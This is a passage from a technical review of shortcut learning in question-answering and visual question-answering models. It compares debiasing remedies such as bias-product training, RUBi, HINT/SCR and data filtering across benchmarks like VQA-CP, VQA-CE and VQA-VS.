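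Puli and colleagues' linear model also complicates Hermann and colleagues' claim that linear networks are unbiased, because it learned this kind of shortcut without nonlinear units. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, while Puli and colleagues' model could use hundreds of noise features to memorise the exceptions.

The argument applies to question answering only when the input determines the answer and the model can find the feature that determines it. "Is there a clock?" may meet both conditions when the photograph is clear. Many VQA questions fail the first condition, because people who saw the same photograph often gave different answers. For a model with poor vision, the earlier explanation still holds, since giving the usual answer improves its training accuracy.

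### Models that did not train on the benchmark

Lai and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues trained their models on the kinds of question they tested, so their results don't apply directly to a large pretrained model that has never trained on a benchmark. Such a model can miss patterns it would pick up with training, as Qwen3-4B did with the answer options in MMLU-Pro.

Pretraining also uses gradient descent, and it affects which features a model can extract easily. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but differ in their pretraining. After the same further training, RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions that none of the three span-extraction shortcuts that Shinoda and colleagues studied could solve. Pretraining can therefore make a model less dependent on shortcuts, as well as more familiar with some of the cues.

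Developers usually train language models further after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training can add a shortcut. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they added a different irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index.

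They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the web-index tag. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% of the time without it. A model trained without the tag searched on only 1.5% of the problems that had it. As in Puli and colleagues' example, the model used a redundant feature, since the content of a training question already showed whether it was about facts or mathematics.

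In the reverse experiment, the mathematics problems in training came with cues that suggested programming, but these cues hardly increased the use of code on factual questions. The proportions in the data were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. They suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. This seems plausible, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes leads to a reward.

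The meaning of the cue also mattered. Putting the programming cues on the factual questions instead raised the rate of searches by at most 3.5 points. Pretraining presumably made a tag that mentions the web easier for the model to connect with searching. This resembles a difference in availability, though it comes from the meaning of the words, not the size of a signal. The comparison between competence and incompetence rests on only two tasks, which differ in many other ways. Because the model was trained on the cues, the experiment shows how further training can give a pretrained model a new shortcut, but not how often models acquire one in pretraining alone.

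## Does one remedy work across the tasks?

If shortcuts in different question answering tasks have the same cause, a remedy that removes the cause should help in all of them. Testing a remedy across tasks can't settle whether they share a cause, because it may help two tasks for different reasons, or fail because it didn't remove the cause. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested one method on both visual question answering and span extraction.

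### Training against a shortcut-only model

The method works like this:

1. Train a simple model that can use only the suspected shortcut. For VQA-CP, this model receives only the question type.
2. Combine its answer probabilities with the main model's, and train the main model so that the combination gives the right answers.
3. Discard the shortcut-only model and test the main model alone.

In the simplest version, the combined probabilities are

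softmax(log *p* + log *b*),

where *p* stands for the main model's probabilities and *b* for the shortcut-only model's. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. The shortcut-only model learns to give "yellow" a probability of 80% for every banana. The main model starts by giving each colour 50%, so its own loss would be −log 0.5 = 0.69 for any banana. When the two models are combined, the loss falls to 0.22 for a yellow banana, which the shortcut already gets right, and rises to 1.61 for a green one. Each green banana changes the main model's scores four times as much as each yellow one, which exactly offsets their rarity.

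Training also doesn't push the main model to learn the shortcut itself. The table gives the average loss of a main model that can't tell the colours apart.

| Main model's probability for "yellow" | Average loss, ordinary training | Average loss, combined training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for learning that bananas are usually yellow, while combined training penalises it.

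The method doesn't make the harder rule faster to learn. For a near-perfect pattern, such as the link between "Is there a clock" and "yes", the gradient for a perfect visual feature starts out as small as it would be in a model that had already learned the pattern, but the shortcut is now in a model that the researchers throw away. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect reduces the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from questions the shortcut solves.

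### Results on images and passages

For SQuAD, the shortcut-only model scored sentences by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. It ignored pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added never repeat those from the question. The table gives accuracy for VQA-CP v2 and F1 for the rest.

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | AddSent | AddOneSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
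|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 42.54 | 53.91 | 80.61 |
| Simple combination | 39.93 | 47.17 | 57.74 | 78.63 |
| Learned weight | 48.69 | 42.25 | 53.51 | 80.39 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 52.05 | 51.84 | 60.66 | 75.94 |

The simple combination helped on the altered SQuAD passages but barely on VQA-CP. In the "learned weight" version, the main model decides how far to trust the shortcut for each question:

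softmax(log *p* + *g* log *b*).

Here *g* is zero or more, and the model computes it from the question and image. For "How many" questions, where the usual answer is "2", *g* was 5.61 for a photograph of two animals and 0.17 for a photograph of 17 birds. This version gained 9.5 points on VQA-CP and nothing on AddSent, where *g* averaged 0.13, so the main model trained almost as if the shortcut-only model weren't there. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that is largest when the weighted shortcut probabilities are close to equal. With the penalty, *g* averaged 5.16 and F1 on AddSent was 9.3 points higher than with ordinary training.

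The penalty may also teach a model to prefer unusual answers. If *g* is 2 in the banana example, the shortcut-only model's 80% counts as 94%. A main model that can't tell the colours apart then does best by giving "yellow" only 20%, which brings the combination back to 80%. On VQA-CP, where the usual answers in training are roughly reversed in testing, such a model would do well without being any better at using the image.

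Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data, so they used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty, which they call an important caveat. They chose 0.36 for VQA-CP and 2.0 for SQuAD. The gain on AddSent also depended on how closely the shortcut-only model matched the attack. When that model included pronouns and numbers, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 5.8.

They saw smaller gains on a third question answering test, made from TriviaQA. When they left all questions about places out of the training data, the method raised exact-match accuracy on those questions from 41.23% to 47.77%. For questions about people, accuracy rose from 39.69% to 44.37%. They didn't test the method on multiple-choice reading or tables.

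These results give some support to the idea that models learn shortcuts through the same mechanism in each task. Ordinary training rewarded the model for using a regularity in the data, and changing that reward changed what the model learned. But the researchers had to identify each shortcut in advance and build a separate model of it, so success on several tasks doesn't mean that the shortcuts entered the data in the same way.

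### RUBi

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) proposed a variant for visual questions. Its shortcut-only part reads the whole question and learns alongside the main model. For each answer, it produces a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the main model's score during training. In the paper's own example, this lowers the loss for a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it for a green one from 0.69 to 1.20.

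RUBi raised the accuracy of its baseline model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11% but lowered it on VQA v2 from 63.10% to 61.16%. The gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions (42.85% to 68.65%) and number questions (12.81% to 20.28%), where a model can most easily raise its score by reversing the usual answers. The score on the "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. On those questions, SAN gained 11 points with RUBi, while UpDn, a popular model that represents an image as a set of detected objects, lost 6.4.

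Cadene and colleagues also compared the image regions the models attended to with the regions people found relevant. On this measure, humans score 0.623 and random attention scores 0. With RUBi, the score went from 0.431 to 0.443 for their baseline, from 0.191 to 0.210 for SAN, and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. Accuracy changed far more than attention did, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

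### Pointing a model at the wrong part of the image

Other researchers tried to make VQA models use the image by training them on which regions matter. Two such methods, HINT and SCR, estimate how sensitive an answer is to each region and train the network to be more sensitive to the relevant ones. HINT identifies the relevant regions from maps of where people looked, and SCR from people's written explanations. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points.

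Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so the network learned to favour irrelevant regions. In others they assigned the scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
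| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the relevant, irrelevant and random versions were not statistically significant. For each method, the version with relevant regions got the same questions right or wrong as the other versions about 90% of the time. The relevance of the regions therefore can't explain the higher scores.

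Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra training target stops the network from fitting the training data so closely. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% on the VQA-CP training questions, and it also fell on the VQA v2 validation set. They suggest that the network forgets some of the usual answers, which helps only when those answers have become wrong.

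To test this, they replaced the image regions with an obviously unhelpful target. For 1% of the training questions, they trained the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one, as well as training it on the usual target. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose to 48.9%. When they applied the zero target to all the questions, accuracy reached 48.2%, although a network that fitted both targets perfectly would halve every score and leave the order of the answers unchanged. The gain must therefore depend on how the training proceeds. A plausible but unproven explanation is that the network forgets the usual answers.

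The versions trained on the relevant regions did base correct answers on a relevant region more often than the others. But the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant ones for only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general idea of visual grounding. They point out that the image features these models receive often lack the information needed to answer the question, so directing a model to the right region may not help. In their experiments, grounding methods were much more effective when the evaluation accounted for this. The experiment with wrong regions shows why HINT and SCR scored well on VQA-CP, but it doesn't show that better grounding is useless.

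The same remedy can work on two tasks whose shortcuts have different causes, because almost anything that disrupts the pattern learned in training can raise accuracy on a shifted test set.

### Shortcuts that combine the question and the image

The methods above mostly target links between a question's wording and its answer. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that also use the image. For each VQA v2 training question, they listed the words in the question, the objects that a detection program found in the photograph, and the answer. They then searched for combinations that occurred about eight times or more and predicted one answer at least 30% of the time.

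Removing redundant rules left about 1.12 million, roughly 90% of which combined words in the question with objects in the photograph. One rule gives the answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions it covered, but it fails on a validation question about the sports field in the background, where the answer is "soccer".

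The researchers built a test set called VQA-CE (for "counterexamples") from the 63,298 validation questions to which at least one rule applied and every rule that applied gave the wrong answer. Another 147,681 questions were "easy", because at least one rule gave the right answer. The researchers trained existing models and remedies on the ordinary VQA v2 training set, so no method could benefit from knowing how VQA-CP reverses the answers. RandImg is the random-photograph method of Teney and colleagues, and LfF is a general method not designed for VQA-CP.

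| Method | VQA-CP v2 | All VQA v2 | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 |
| UpDn with Clark and colleagues' penalty version | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 |
| UpDn with RandImg | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 |
| UpDn with LfF | 39.49 | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 |
| ViLBERT, pretrained on images and captions | not given | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

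The seven remedies that Dancette and colleagues tested changed scores on the counterexamples by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. RandImg gained 15.6 points on VQA-CP but 0.50 on the counterexamples.

UpDn's low score on the counterexamples doesn't by itself prove that it used the rules, since questions with unexpected answers may be harder for other reasons. The comparison between remedies avoids this problem, because every method was tested on the same questions. There is also more direct evidence that models used some of the rules. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contains a skateboard. It covered 31 validation questions and was wrong on four. UpDn and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four, while a question-only model never did. Dancette and colleagues picked this rule because it matched the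 models' answers so closely, which means it isn't typical of all 1.12 million rules.

The failure is compatible with a shared cause, because blocking one shortcut doesn't give a network a general preference for the intended rule. A shortcut-only model that doesn't receive the image can't represent a rule about rackets in the image, so the main model can still lower its training loss by learning that rule.

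### Nine shortcuts and nine test sets

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, tested this more systematically. (The first author is Qingyi Si, not the Chenglei Si of the BERT experiments.) Their benchmark, VQA-VS, covers nine shortcuts based on the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or combinations of these.

They pooled the VQA v2 training and validation questions and randomly assigned 70% to training, 5% to validation and 25% to an ordinary test set. They then built nine shifted test sets from that test set. For the keyword shortcut, for example, they grouped test questions by the word most strongly associated with the answer, such as "banana". In each group with an uneven distribution of answers, they kept only the questions with rare answers. They left the training data unchanged, so the usual answers were not reversed.

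The next table includes three versions of Clark and colleagues' penalty method, which differ in the input given to the shortcut-only model. LXMERT is a model pretrained on a large amount of image and text data.

| Test set | UpDn | Shortcut-only model sees question type | Sees whole question | Sees image | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 32.43 | 33.36 | 31.42 | 31.77 | 36.46 |
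| Keyword | 45.10 | 43.97 | 45.23 | 44.35 | 51.95 |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29 | 53.23 | 56.10 | 54.96 | 63.22 |
| Object | 33.39 | 33.72 | 32.19 | 33.12 | 37.69 |
| Average of all nine | 46.80 | 45.85 | 46.51 | 46.38 | 53.70 |
| Ordinary test | 65.20 | 56.89 | 64.01 | 64.67 | 72.21 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.57 | 52.01 | 47.12 | 40.69 | 47.19 |

The version that targets question types gained 10.4 points on VQA-CP but only 0.9 on the comparable test set here, and its average over the nine sets fell. Its small gain on the object set may not be transfer, since about half of that set's questions are also in the question-type set. The version that uses the whole question did better on all five sets that involve keywords and worse on the other four. The version that uses the image didn't improve results on any set. Each version's gains on these sets roughly follow what its shortcut-only model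 could learn, and all are under one point.

RUBi did even worse, lowering its base model's average over the nine sets from 42.65% to 38.73%. It also lowered the score on the question-type set from 27.33% to 21.79%, even though it targets question wording. Si, Meng and colleagues suggest that learning less from common examples hurts a model's general ability. Another method, SSL, beat UpDn by 0.24 points when they used the shifted test sets to choose which version of the model to test, but fell 1.18 points behind when they used the ordinary validation set.

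The pretrained model LXMERT beat UpDn on every test set, but its lead was about the same on the shifted sets (6.9 points) as on the ordinary test (7.0), so the gap between the two kinds of test didn't shrink. It was better at answering questions but not noticeably less dependent on the usual answers. ViLBERT's results on VQA-CE are slightly more encouraging, because it led UpDn by more on the counterexamples (5.3 points) than on the easy questions (3.8).

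Changing the training data had a more uniform effect. Si, Meng and colleagues varied the share of training questions with common answers while keeping the total number fixed. As that share rose, UpDn's accuracy on rare answers fell substantially for all nine shortcuts. Its accuracy on common answers levelled off once they made up only about 30% of the data. Part of the fall must come from having fewer rare answers to learn from, as in Lai and colleagues' experiment with SQuAD. Still, the pattern was the same for passages and images. This is better evidence for a common cause than the results from the training methods, because it doesn't depend on guessing which shortcut to block.

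### Training only on questions that need the video

Researchers can apply a similar idea to current vision-language models by filtering the data used for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) started with Video-R1-260K, a set of about 263,000 questions about videos and images. They gave GPT-5-mini only the text of each question and any answer options, and kept the 181,710 questions (69.1%) that it got wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with reinforcement learning.

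The table shows average accuracy on three video benchmarks by the number of frames the model received from each video. The columns marked "visual" include only questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text.

| Training | 16 frames, all | 16 frames, visual | 64 frames, all | 64 frames, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.6 | 42.9 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| All questions (Video-R1) | 52.0 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
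| Filtered questions | 56.8 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 47.9 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6.2 points over training on all the questions probably overstates the benefit of filtering. The scores for "all questions" are identical to those of Video-R1, an existing model with its own training recipe, so the two models may differ in more than their data. Video-R1 also scored below the original model, so the gain over the original model was smaller, at 2.2 to 2.4 points. Training on a random 69.1% of the questions, with everything else unchanged, would give a fairer comparison.

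The filtered model improved on the original about as much on all questions as on the visual ones. With 16 frames, it gained 2.2 points on all questions and 2.3 on the visual ones, and with 64 frames it gained 2.3 and 1.6. If the training had mainly taught the model to rely less on text, the gains should have been larger on the visual questions. TW-GRPO, which changes the training procedure instead of removing text-answerable questions, scored slightly higher than the filtered model on the visual questions with 64 frames (48.2%).

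As with SWAG, a stronger model may be able to answer questions that were chosen because a weaker one could not. VideoMME, one of the three benchmarks, already excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly answers 58.2% of the remaining questions from the text alone, compared with 25% for guessing.

Adding solved examples to the prompt requires no retraining, and it helped more widely. In the study described earlier, Wang and colleagues also tested five families of models with roughly 30 billion parameters on their mix of ordinary and contradicting images. With 16 examples, overall accuracy rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points, depending on the family, and accuracy rose in 23 of the 25 combinations of family and task. This suggests that errors on different visual tasks share a common element, an expectation that outweighs evidence the model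 can use.

The remedy has limits that fit this explanation. When given the examples, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on contradicting images in a task that asked which way an object faced, perhaps because it couldn't do the task well enough for the examples to help. The examples also came from the same task as the question. Choosing contradicting images for them requires knowing what kind of mistake to expect, as does building a shortcut-only model.
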